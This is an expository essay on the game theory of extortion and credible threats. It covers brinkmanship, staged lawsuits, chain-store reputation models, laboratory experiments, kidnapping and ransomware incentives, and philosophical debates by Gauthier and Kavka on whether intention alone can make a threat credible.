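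If losses hurt more as a country gets poorer, there may be no peaceful equilibrium. In another of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, the victim would have to raise its payments by roughly two thirds of a unit per period forever, and would rather fight at once. Schwarz and Sonin think this may explain why rulers such as Louis XVI refused to make concessions. These rulers feared that any concession would give the opposition the power to demand more.

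It is doubtful that Alice is extorting Bob over the letters. She would have sold them to the magazine even if she had been certain that Bob would never pay, so his payment compensates her for a lost sale. The case would be different if she had paid a burglar $800 to steal them. She would not have done that for the magazine's $500 alone, but once she has the letters, the $800 is already spent, and selling them to the magazine is her best option if Bob refuses to pay. Her threat would still be credible, but the harm to Bob would arise only because she had hoped to get money from him.

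### A button that usually does nothing

The threats discussed so far inflict all their harm at once. Schwarz and Sonin's main result concerns brinkmanship, which they define as the ability to take a visible step that has some probability of causing an outcome both sides want to avoid. They compare it to shooting over someone's head.

Suppose Alice's button works only one time in a hundred. She can press it as often as she likes, and Bob sees her do it. If it goes off, he loses $10,000, she loses $500 and the game is over. Otherwise nothing happens. She demands $50 a month, and they both expect the following. Bob pays every month. If he misses a payment, Alice presses the button once, and if nothing happens he starts paying again the next month. But if she doesn't press it after a missed payment, he concludes that she never will, and he never pays again.

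Suppose Bob has just missed a payment. If Alice does nothing, she gets no more payments. If she presses, she has a 1 per cent chance of losing $500 and a 99 per cent chance of restoring a series of payments worth $4,950, so pressing is worth about $4,895 to her on average. She presses without being forced to, because she wants to be paid next month.

Bob knows this when he decides whether to pay. Paying forever costs him $5,000 in present value. If he skips one payment, he faces a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000, which costs him $100 on average, and a 99 per cent chance of going back to payments worth $4,950. Skipping therefore costs him $5,000.50 on average, so he is 50 cents better off paying, but he would refuse a demand for $51 a month.

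Alice could ask for more if she could respond faster. If Bob's payments fell due every day and she pressed the button after each one he missed, he would be willing to pay about $97 a month. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the blackmailer can repeat the step frequently and extract almost everything the victim stands to lose. Alice can get nearly the full $10,000 with a button that fails ninety-nine times in a hundred, though she would get nothing with one that always worked.

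In general, let *q* be the chance that a step causes the disaster, *C* what the disaster would cost the threatener, and *S* the value of the payments that will resume if it doesn't happen. Since doing nothing is worth zero, the step is worth taking when

(1 − *q*) × *S* > *q* × *C*.

With *S* at $4,950 and *C* at $500, this holds for any *q* below about 91 per cent. It cannot hold when *q* is 100 per cent, because if the disaster were certain, nobody would be left to collect from. The risk has to be small only if the disaster would be terrible for the threatener. Even if the disaster would cost Alice $100,000, ten times what it would cost Bob, a 1 per cent risk would still be worth taking, because the risk would cost her $1,000 on average and the restored payments would be worth nearly five times as much.

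Inflicting certain harm in small amounts works the same way. Schwarz and Sonin compare a manager who can only fire a worker with one who can impose penalties of any size. The first gets just enough effort to make the worker worth keeping, and the second can get more, possibly without ever imposing a penalty. They use the same idea to explain Henry Kissinger's 1957 complaint that the United States had never turned its nuclear superiority into political advantage. A nuclear bomb can't easily do a small amount of damage, whereas a conventional air force can do a little or a lot.

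Their historical example is the French diplomat d'Eon de Beaumont, who blackmailed Louis XV from London. D'Eon had secret letters about French preparations to invade Britain, and he demanded money and permission to stay in England. His threat to publish the letters seemed empty because publishing them could have made him a despised traitor in both countries. He then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the text and vague hints, any of which might have led the English to steal the rest. France let him stay and gave him an allowance.

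### What the result depends on

Alice's threat works because Bob would stop paying if she let even one missed payment pass. If he went on paying anyway, she would have no reason to press, and he would soon notice that he could stop paying. There is also an equilibrium in which he never pays and she never presses, because if she expects him to refuse whatever she does, pressing only exposes her to a loss. Schwarz and Sonin have therefore shown that extortion without a commitment device can succeed between rational agents, but not that it will.

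Schwarz and Sonin's model also allows for regular violence. In one equilibrium, the victim pays half of what it could lose, except for one month a year when it pays nothing. The aggressor then takes the risky step and the payments resume. If the aggressor skipped the step, it would never receive another payment, and if the victim paid during that month, its payments would rise to nine tenths of what it could lose. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that the Irish Republican Army's bombing campaign and Britain's slow concessions may have followed such a pattern. But their model also allows for steady tribute and for no payment at all, so it gives little guidance about which outcome to expect. In *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, Yared (2010) assumes that only the victim knows what its concessions cost, and reaches the more definite conclusion that war is necessary to sustain peace.

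The threatener also needs an unlimited supply of steps. Suppose Alice's button will stop working after ten presses. After the tenth, she can no longer threaten Bob, so he will not pay her again. She would gain nothing from the tenth press, so she would not make it. Bob can work this out, so he stops paying once she has only one press left. That makes the ninth press pointless too, and so on back to the first. Schwarz and Sonin note that the victim pays nothing if the blackmailer can inflict harm only a finite number of times. The limit matters only if both sides know where it is. If the button had a small, constant chance of breaking with each press, no press would be certain to be the last, and Bob could not reason backward from it.

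D'Eon's scraps of text may be a weaker threat than Alice's faulty button, because he could no longer threaten to publish a scrap once he had published it. He could only keep going by leaking less and less. If Alice presses the button and nothing happens, her next threat is as large as the last.

### Lawsuits that would lose money

A threat with a known last step can succeed if carrying out that step is profitable. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk discovered this by asking why defendants settle lawsuits that would cost the plaintiff more than the plaintiff could win. In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996), he explains that plaintiffs pay the costs of a suit over time rather than all at once.

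*The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) works through one of his examples. A plaintiff expects to win 100, but each side would have to spend 140 on the case. If she had to spend it all at once, she would lose 40 by suing, so the defendant could ignore her. Now suppose the case has two stages, each costing each side 70. Once she reaches the second stage, she can spend another 70 to win 100, so she will go on. At that point the defendant stands to lose 170, and the plaintiff would accept anything above 30. With equal bargaining power, they settle for 100. She therefore knows at the start that she can spend 70 to reach a settlement of 100, so her threat to begin is credible too. The defendant also knows this, so he pays her 100 before either side has spent anything.

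The plaintiff's suit is extortion by the counterfactual test, because she would not have sued if she had been certain that the defendant would not settle. Unlike Alice, she can count on a court to award her money if she finishes the case. In *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk adds that dividing the litigation costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt her.

New information can still make the threat empty. Suppose both sides will learn after the first stage whether the award will be 130 or 70, with equal chances. If it is 70, the plaintiff will drop the case, because continuing would cost her as much as she would win. At the start, the suit is therefore worth only 65 to her, less than the 70 she must spend on the first stage, so the defendant can ignore her again.

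### Is an uncontrolled risk a commitment device?

Schelling described threats of this kind, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", long before anyone modelled them. If one person in a rowing boat tells the other, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat so that it may tip over is more persuasive. Similarly, threatening to jump while standing at the edge of a cliff would not frighten anyone, because the person making the threat could always decide not to. Schelling instead describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, on which someone may slip despite trying not to.

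He also explains why a threat of this kind should carry only a limited risk. Suppose a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and says he will crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to start carrying out the threat to make it, and the hitchhiker needs time to understand and comply. This makes sense for the driver only if the speed is unlikely to kill them both in the meantime.

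The Cuban missile crisis is the standard historical case. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, argue that a simple American threat does not adequately explain why the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. They describe events that neither government fully controlled. Cuban gunners fired on American reconnaissance planes, and an American U-2 was shot down over the island. The Soviet leadership twice drafted orders allowing its commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, then cancelled them before sending them. Each day of the standoff could have led to war even if neither leader chose it.

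Dixit and colleagues call brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". In their view, the threatener must arrange in advance to give up control over whether the disaster happens, while keeping control over how likely it is. There is a good argument that this is a commitment device, because Alice's threat depends on her being unable to intervene. If she could see that the button was about to trigger the disaster and stop it, she would always do so, and pressing it would carry no risk.

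Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a world war if a certain combination comes up. The box is a full commitment device because its owner cannot turn it off until the Russians comply, even if he no longer wants to impose the risk. Alice's button does nothing unless she presses it, and each time Bob misses a payment she is free to leave it alone. She loses control only over the consequences of a press she has already made, which is true of almost any harmful act, including firing a gun. If that were enough to make something a commitment device, nearly every act would be one, and the claim that extortion requires such a device would be nearly trivial. The manager's small penalties don't need an element of chance.

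Losing control also has a drawback that is not visible in the peaceful equilibrium. In *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise*, two parties bargain under a rule that gives each failure to agree a small chance of setting off a crisis. The rule makes agreement more likely but also increases the risk of a crisis. When gridlock is severe, the rule leaves the parties worse off overall, but one of them may still want it because it improves that party's bargaining position.

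### Which assumptions each model drops

The argument that extortion needs a commitment device assumes that the parties meet only once and that the threat is costly to carry out. When Shavell and Spier drop only the first assumption, the victim still pays nothing. In the case of the letters, they drop both. Dropping the second is enough to make the threat credible, and the open-ended relationship is needed only to make the promise credible too.

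Bebchuk keeps the single encounter and a lawsuit that loses money overall, but he divides the suit into stages, so that a plaintiff who has started has reason to finish. Schwarz and Sonin drop both the single encounter and the all-or-nothing harm. Their blackmailer would still be worse off if the disaster happened, and she can back down after any refusal. The victim knows this and pays anyway, because she would lose his future payments if she backed down.

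## Reputation and doubt about what an opponent is like

The threateners considered so far each deal with a single victim. If Alice has a series of targets, frightening the later ones may give her another reason to press her button. Whether this works on rational targets depends on how sure they are of what she is like.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten raised the problem in 1978 with a story about a chain store that has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, one competitor decides whether to open a rival shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If it enters and the chain store shares the market, each gets 2. If the chain store starts a price war instead, each gets 0.

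Fighting the early entrants seems the obvious choice for the chain store. Suppose it plans to fight in the first seventeen towns and share in the last three. If the plan keeps all seventeen competitors out, the store earns 91, compared with 40 from sharing everywhere. Even if ten of them enter before the rest are deterred, it earns 41.

Backward induction gives a different answer. In the twentieth town the chain store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor will enter whatever happened earlier. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot keep anyone out of the twentieth, so the chain store will share there too, and so on back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed people to ignore it, and he looked for the explanation in the limits of human rationality.

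The same reasoning protects Alice's targets. If she threatens ten people who all know that pressing costs her $500, the tenth will refuse, so the ninth will too, and so on back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is strange, because even if the chain store had fought every previous entrant, the next one would still be certain that the store would not fight this time.

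The argument works only if everyone can foresee a last encounter. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series never ends, fighting every entrant can be an equilibrium. But never fighting is also an equilibrium, as are uncountably many patterns in between, so assuming endless repetition again doesn't let us predict what will happen.

### A small chance is enough

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the last encounter, but its entrants think there is a small chance that the monopolist gains from a fight. In the button example, each target assigns some probability *p* to Alice being a punisher, who presses after every refusal. If she is ordinary, pressing costs her $500, which she would rather keep. Alice knows which type she is. She approaches her targets one at a time, and each sees how she treated the earlier ones.

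The last target knows that an ordinary Alice will not press, so he pays only if *p* is above 0.1, the same critical risk as before.

With two targets left, an ordinary Alice may want to press after a refusal, because it might persuade the last target to pay. Suppose *p* is 2 per cent. If ordinary Alices always pressed, the last target would learn nothing from a press. He would still put the chance that she is a punisher at 2 per cent and refuse, leaving her $500 poorer. If ordinary Alices never pressed, a press would prove that she was a punisher and the last target would pay, so an ordinary Alice would gain by pressing. In equilibrium she therefore presses just often enough that a press raises the last target's estimate to exactly 10 per cent.

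By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, his estimate after a press is *p* divided by the total chance of a press. For his estimate to rise from 2 per cent to 10, the total chance of a press has to be 20 per cent. Two percentage points of this come from the punisher and the other eighteen from an ordinary Alice imitating her. The last target is then indifferent and pays half the time, so a press earns an ordinary Alice $500 on average, which is what it costs her.

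The second-to-last target therefore faces a 20 per cent chance of ruin if he refuses, even though he is almost sure that Alice is ordinary, so he pays. In general his risk is *p*/0.1, which exceeds 10 per cent whenever *p* is above 0.01. The same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.001 with three targets left, and 0.1 to the power *k* with *k* targets left. For other demands, the demand divided by the threatened loss replaces 0.1.

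With three or more targets left and *p* still at 2 per cent, an ordinary Alice would press after every refusal. If she did, the next target would still think there was a 2 per cent chance that she was a punisher, which is enough to make him pay. If she didn't press, everyone would know she was ordinary and nobody would pay her again. So if she starts with ten targets, the first nine pay, the last refuses, and she collects $9,000 without pressing the button.

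If *p* were zero, she would collect nothing, but for any *p* above zero, however small, the average take per target approaches the full demand as the series gets longer. Kreps and Wilson draw attention to this jump. In Alice's case, a one-in-a-million doubt is enough to make a target pay if six more come after him.

The result passes a stricter version of Selten's test, which also requires the targets' beliefs to be consistent with everyone's strategies. Kreps and Wilson prove that if a fight never makes the monopolist look less likely to be tough, only one pattern of play passes, except at borderline values of *p*. Doubt therefore leads to a definite prediction, unlike endless repetition.

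Milgrom and Roberts calculate how many challenges a player can face before a tough reputation deters everyone. Suppose Alice raises her demand to $2,500 and presses after every refusal. A target who refuses must think the chance of a press is below one quarter, so each time she presses after a refusal, the estimated chance that she is a punisher more than quadruples. Because that chance cannot exceed 100 per cent, she will meet at most four refusals if it starts at one in a thousand, however many people she threatens. She will meet at most nine if it starts at one in a million, and at most fourteen if it starts at one in a billion.

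Alice must also care enough about what she can get from later targets. With her costs, Kreps and Wilson's formula implies that she would stop imitating a punisher if a dollar from the next target were worth less than 33 cents to her now.

### Where the doubt comes from

This extortion requires no commitment device, but it may still depend on targets suspecting that there is one. Milgrom and Roberts suggest several reasons why entrants might suspect that a firm will always fight. The firm may have bound itself in advance, or the price war may serve its interests in some larger contest. A committee may run the firm without any consistent aim, or the firm may have misjudged its rivals. If targets suspect that Alice has bound herself, she benefits from a device she doesn't have. When she faces a long series of targets, a fake device works even if only a tiny share of devices are genuine.

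The targets need not have any doubt about Alice herself. Selten's argument requires her motives to be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Milgrom and Roberts construct a case in which her motives are not quite common knowledge. In a version with the button, pressing costs $200, there are two targets, and Alice is ordinary. The first target knows that she is. The second either knows it too or thinks there is an even chance that she is a punisher, and Alice considers these two possibilities equally likely. If the first target refuses and she doesn't press, the second will refuse as well. If she presses, the second will pay $1,000 if he is uninformed, so she gains $300 on average after the cost of pressing. The first target can work out that she would press, so he pays. He pays even when the second target is informed and all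 three of them know that Alice would rather not press.

Kreps and Wilson acknowledge a weakness in this kind of explanation. They suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt, and game theory provides no way to tell which doubts people will have. If Bob's main worry were that Alice might be someone who ruins only the people who pay her, the same method would give him a reason to refuse.

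In organized crime, a gang's own choices can create this doubt. Suppose a gang can invest in the means of violence in advance, and its potential victims cannot tell whether it has. When there are few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. When there are many, every subgame perfect equilibrium involves extortion and some expected violence. This result holds without assuming that the gang might be irrational, because the victims are unsure only whether it found the investment worthwhile.

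These models leave out some drawbacks of a reputation for punishing people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible but also shows that the threatener is highly uncooperative. Doing so also rules out profitable trade with the victim and may make other people less willing to cooperate.

### Targets with a reputation for refusing

The chain-store model also applies to a target who faces many extortionists. Suppose that kidnapping groups decide in turn whether to seize a government's citizens. Once a group has a hostage, an ordinary government would rather pay. But the groups think there is a small chance that this government never pays. An ordinary government may therefore refuse early demands to deter later groups.

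How well this works depends on what the kidnappers stand to gain and lose. If a ransom is worth nine times what they lose when a kidnapping fails, the last group will stay away only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of a refusal. The threshold for each earlier group is 0.9 times the threshold for the group after it, so a 2 per cent chance that the government never pays would deter a group only if at least thirty-seven more opportunities came after it. If kidnappers lost as much from a failure as they gained from a ransom, five more would be enough. A government that makes kidnappers lose more when they fail can therefore rely much less on its reputation to deter them.

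Refusing can also do far more harm than paying a ransom, since the hostage may die. Kreps and Wilson find that a reputation can still be worth building when a defender loses more from one fight than it gains from deterring one challenge, as long as enough challenges lie ahead.

When the same two parties keep meeting, both can bluff. Kreps and Wilson analyse this case too, with an entrant who may be a type that always enters. The result resembles Chicken. In each round, an ordinary player has a small chance of giving way, and whoever gives way first is exposed as ordinary and loses the rest of the game.

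They obtain an exact solution for a version in which the parties interact continuously for small stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the threatener always punishes and *q* the probability that the target always refuses. The target starts with the upper hand if *q* is greater than *p* to the power *c*, where

*c* = *b* / ((1 − *b*) × *a*).

Here *b* is the demand divided by the harm, and *a* is the payment divided by what it costs the threatener to punish. With stakes in the same proportions as Alice's button, *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 2, so *c* is one eighteenth. If Bob thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Alice always punishes, he has the upper hand only if she thinks it more than 80 per cent likely that he never pays. If her demand were half the harm, 14 per cent would be enough. A reputation for stubbornness is therefore a much better defence when the demand is large relative to the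 harm than when it is small.

A target who will never meet another extortionist has little reason to pretend to be stubborn, because only later targets would benefit. Kreps and Wilson find that when each entrant plays only once, an ordinary entrant nearly always backs off at the start.

### When both sides may be stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, apply the same idea to two parties bargaining over how to divide a sum. Each has a small probability of being an obstinate type that insists on a fixed share. An ordinary party can accept the other's demand or pretend to be obstinate and wait. Levin (2006), in lecture notes with the same title, compares the model to a war of attrition, in which both sides bear costs until one gives up.

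For example, suppose that a patient woman and a less patient man are dividing $90. A month's delay costs her 1 per cent of whatever she ends up with, and costs him 2 per cent of whatever he ends up with. She demands $60, which leaves him $30, and he demands $45, which leaves her $45. If he waits a month instead of accepting the $30, he loses 60 cents, but he gains $15 if she gives in first. He is willing to wait only if the chance of her giving in that month is at least 4 per cent. If she waits instead of accepting the $45, she loses 45 cents and also gains $15 if he gives in, so she needs a chance of only 3 per cent. In equilibrium, each gives in at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

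Her reputation therefore grows faster than his. If she were ordinary, she would be more likely than he would to have given in by now, so her holding out is stronger evidence that she is obstinate. He would be the last to be believed, and to make up for this he has to give in at the very beginning with some probability. That probability is 68 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, and 97 per cent if the chance is one in a million. He has this disadvantage whenever he asks for more than $30.

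The general result in *Bargaining and reputation* is that there is a single equilibrium, which involves wasteful delay. As obstinate types become rare, the delay vanishes and, if there are enough kinds of obstinate type on both sides, the shares become inversely proportional to the parties' rates of impatience, which gives $60 and $30 here. It does not matter who makes offers and when, as long as both can make them often.

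Extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining, so the threatener may not have the advantage. Either side can pretend to be someone who will never give in, and the outcome depends on which side is hurt less by waiting. A kidnapper whom the police may find at any moment, for example, is in the position of the impatient side.

### Laboratory chain stores

In the laboratory, experimenters can set each player's gains from fighting and control what the others know about them. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had one monopolist face a series of different entrants over eight periods. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by letting an entrant in, and "strong" ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought all the entrants in the early periods, as the reputation models predict. But they also did so when the experimenters had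 created no strong monopolists, a case where backward induction implies that nobody should fight. Several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions also failed.

One explanation is that people bring their own doubts into the laboratory. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) studied a promise instead of a threat. One player decided whether to lend, and the other then repaid or kept the money. They played eight times, and there was a small, controlled chance that the borrower's payoffs made repayment the better choice. The theory predicts that ordinary borrowers will repay at first and default more often toward the end. Play roughly followed this pattern, and the deviations were consistent with players having a "homemade prior" of about 17 per cent that a borrower would cooperate against his own interest.

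If Bob thought there was a 17 per cent chance that Alice was vengeful, he would pay her even in a single encounter. But people may be less ready to suspect strangers of spite than to believe they are honest. Camerer and Weigelt also inferred the 17 per cent from how people played, so it may partly reflect other causes of the same behaviour, such as confusion.

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested whether people fight more when they have more opponents left to deter. They used Jung and colleagues' payoffs, under which an uncommitted defender got 160 for letting an entrant in and 70 for fighting. Each defender faced either four or eight entrants, who knew only that one defender in three was committed to fighting. In theory, uncommitted defenders should let early entrants in much more often when they face four entrants than when they face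 eight.

Early on, defenders facing four entrants fought just as often as those facing eight. Defenders fought too little against early entrants and too much against late ones, although they fought more as they gained experience. A reputation did protect them, because entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge. This is good evidence that past behaviour influences opponents, since the entrants had almost no other information, but much weaker evidence that people calculate the value of a reputation as the models assume. Tingley and Walter also warn that undergraduates' behaviour in a laboratory does not show what state leaders will do.

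The theory also treats a series of strangers and a single repeated opponent alike, as long as only one side's motives are in doubt. *Information value and externalities in reputation building* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling, 2011) found that long-run opponents challenged the reputation builder significantly more than strangers did. This makes sense if they were trying to learn about the builder, because a long-run opponent can use what a challenge reveals, whereas a stranger risks a loss to gain information that only later opponents can use. An extortionist may therefore do better by spreading its demands over many victims who never coordinate.

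In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Tingley and Walter let defenders send threats that cost nothing. The threats deterred opponents in early periods, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight. In a model where people care only about money, a threat can make a defender more eager to fight only if it changes what the defender stands to gain by fighting.

### Price wars, kidnapping and ransomware

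Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe a threatener's reputation or motives. Milgrom and Roberts mention the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States to compete with Maxwell House. They think these may have influenced Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. They also mention shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter anyone else.

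The history of American sugar refining provides firmer evidence. The American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated the industry after the Sugar Trust was formed, sometimes charged prices below its costs, but only when the relative cost to itself was small. The clearest effect was that new entrants and small rivals sold out to it for less, partly because of its reputation as a willing predator. The price wars may also have discouraged others from building refineries, but this is less certain, because nobody can count the refineries that would otherwise have been built.

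In the models, kidnappers seize fewer citizens of countries that refuse to pay. Simply comparing countries cannot test this prediction, because a country whose citizens often work in dangerous places will have more kidnappings and more occasions to pay, even if paying does not encourage kidnapping. Kidnappers may also not know their victims' nationality when they seize them. Following each country over time removes some of the differences between countries, but a rise in kidnappings can still cause a rise in ransoms rather than the reverse. A government's announced policy is also a poor measure of its reputation. Some governments that signed the G8 commitment reportedly kept paying, and kidnappers may know more about these payments than researchers do.

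In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. They lose almost nothing by withholding the key, so the victim has little reason to doubt the threat. The victim has more reason to doubt the promise to restore the files, because a criminal who has been paid gains nothing more from this victim by keeping it. Camerer and Weigelt's lending game is therefore a closer model than the chain-store game, with the criminal in the borrower's place. A gang has a reason to hand over the keys as long as it expects more victims, but loses that reason when it is about to disband.

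Researchers cannot tell from records of who paid how much this reputation matters, since a victim may pay because it trusts the gang or because it has no backups and is desperate. They would need to compare similar victims who had heard different things about whether the same gang kept its word. This comparison would still not show whether refusing to pay reduces later attacks, because a victim that refuses bears the whole loss, while any deterrent effect is spread over everyone the gang might have attacked next.

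## Whether a rational agent can commit by intention alone

Suppose that Alice will threaten Bob once, that nobody else will ever hear of it, and that Bob knows exactly what she wants. Neither concern for her reputation nor doubt about her motives can then make the threat credible. Some philosophers think she could still make it credible without a machine, a forfeit or a delegate, by deciding to carry it out if he refused and being the kind of agent that does what it has decided to do.

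Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what one now prefers. If rational agents can be resolute, they may not need to penalize or eliminate their other options, and precommitment devices may only make up for an irrational lack of resolve. Andreou is mainly interested in cooperation and self-control, but the point also applies to threats. On this view, an extortionist who needed such a device would not be fully rational.

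### From a rational intention to a rational act

David Gauthier defended this idea for threats in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He considered a nation that could probably prevent a nuclear attack, but only by genuinely intending to retaliate. The nation wants to minimize harm to everyone, so if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only make things worse. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) restates his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows with Alice in the nation's place.

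1. Alice has better prospects if she forms a genuine intention to press after a refusal than if she doesn't, so forming it is rational.
2. A rational agent cannot form an intention to do something that she expects to be irrational when the time comes.
3. Alice can therefore form the intention only if pressing after a refusal would be rational.
4. Since forming the intention is rational, pressing after a refusal must be rational too, even though it costs her $500 and gets her nothing.

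Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can reverse the argument and say that because pressing is irrational, Alice cannot rationally intend to press, however much she would profit from intending it. MacIntosh says that Gauthier's version, taken at face value, resembles arguing that something must be true because one would benefit if it were.

Gauthier changes the test for a rational act. An ordinary maximizer picks the act with the best expected results each time it chooses. Gauthier's agent first picks the disposition with the best expected results, and an act is rational if it expresses that disposition. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is 60 per cent likely to pay once he sees that she would press if he refused. Adopting that disposition is then worth $400 to her on average, because she has a 60 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $500. If he refuses, she presses,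 and Gauthier sees no reason for her to reconsider, because she allowed for his refusal when she adopted the disposition.

MacIntosh reports Mark Vorobej's objection that the best disposition changes once the threat has failed. Before Bob answers, a disposition to press may earn Alice $1,000. Once he has refused, it can only cost her $500, so by Gauthier's own test she should drop it. Gauthier thought that reconsidering at this point would count the risk of failure twice. But the original calculation also included the chance that Bob would pay, which is now gone. Brams and Kilgour, who have written on nuclear deterrence, think Gauthier's calculation is sensible only when precommitments assure that the retaliator will act. If they are right, his agent needs a commitment device as well as an intention.

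### Kavka's paradox and the toxin

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) accepts that it may be right to intend an act but denies that this makes the act right. He describes a defender who can probably prevent a terrible offence only by intending to harm innocent people in return. The two harms are about equal, bluffing is unlikely to work because the other side would find out, and the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that the defender ought to form the intention because it can save lives whether or not he acts on it.

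But Kavka also thinks that a rational and moral defender cannot form the intention to retaliate, which makes him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The defender could pledge to retaliate and might even make himself disposed to do it. However, Kavka counts a disposition as a rational intention only if it comes from the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and the defender knows that he would have conclusive reasons against retaliating.

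*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) removes the enemy and the moral stakes. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and the money will be in your account hours before the time comes. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill.

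Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument that you can't win the prize. You know tonight that tomorrow you will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to, and you cannot intend to do what you rightly believe to be fundamentally irrational. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* attributes the obstacle to psychology rather than to standards of rationality. An ordinary person expects to have no motive tomorrow that could explain her drinking the toxin on purpose, so she cannot form the intention.

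Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies that a rational person would drink, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Suppose you could win the million dollars by having yourself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin. The money would surely be worth it, and making up your mind to drink would save you the unpleasant night.

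However, the couch is a commitment device, and it works because the person on it has no decision left to make. The example shows that guaranteeing that one will drink would be worth the illness, but not that someone who already has the money and is still free to choose has a reason to drink.

David Lewis (1984) argues in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, so one can consistently call the first right and the second wrong. He sees no reason to believe Gauthier's claim that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must accept the acts it requires.

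Lewis's position leaves open how anyone forms such an intention, and he concedes that muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice is not enough. To implant an intention in yourself, you would need to implant something that would move you to act, which would be a desire. He thinks acting on that desire would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would serve that one desire and frustrate the rest.

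### Why Gauthier gave up single threats

By 1994 Gauthier had come to think that his defence of threats was mistaken, but he still thought that a rational agent could bind itself by an assurance, meaning a sincere statement that it will do something for another party. In his main example, two neighbouring farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they harvested both crops together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, helping her in return would take work and gain him nothing. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help him only if he really means to help her.

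Gauthier's new test compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. If the first farmer keeps his word, he does worse than if he cheated but better than if he had said nothing and harvested alone. He therefore has reason to keep it, and because he knows this in advance, he can give the assurance sincerely. Drinking the toxin also passes the test, since a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither.

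Alice's threat fails this test because she has $9,500 if she presses after a refusal, and she would have $10,000 if she had never threatened Bob. Someone who has to keep an assurance has usually got what they wanted from it, whereas someone who has to carry out a threat has just learned that making it left them worse off. Alice may have known that Bob had a 40 per cent chance of refusing, but she did not know that he would. Gauthier came to think that she would be ignoring this new knowledge if she pressed.

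The test also rules out some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if he and his neighbour work alone. If they help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, for an average of 6.4. He would like to promise his help, but if he were unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. The only promise he can sincerely make is therefore to help if he is lucky. That isn't enough for the neighbour, who gets 9 by working alone and would get only 8 on average from such a promise.

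Gauthier's solution is to judge a whole policy of making and keeping commitments. This makes it rational again to carry out some threats. Suppose Alice adopts a policy of threatening ten people and carrying out the threat whenever one refuses. If six refuse and four pay, she gains $4,000 and loses $3,000. She is still $1,000 better off than if she had never started, so by Gauthier's test she should carry out even the last of those threats. With seven refusals she would be $500 behind and should stop.

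Unlike a chain store that fights only to protect its reputation, one that reasoned in Gauthier's way might fight even in the last town, because its past gains count in favour of the policy of fighting. If the last competitor knows this and stays out, backward induction never gets started.

Even a profitable policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat. Suppose pressing cost Alice $10,000 and each of the ten people had a 95 per cent chance of paying. Each threat would gain her $450 on average, so she could make it under his 1984 view. But pressing after a single refusal would cost her more than the other nine people could pay her. She would then do better to break with the policy, and because she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier adds that threats might always be irrational among fully rational people, because they might have a policy of resisting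 threats.

### Changing what one wants

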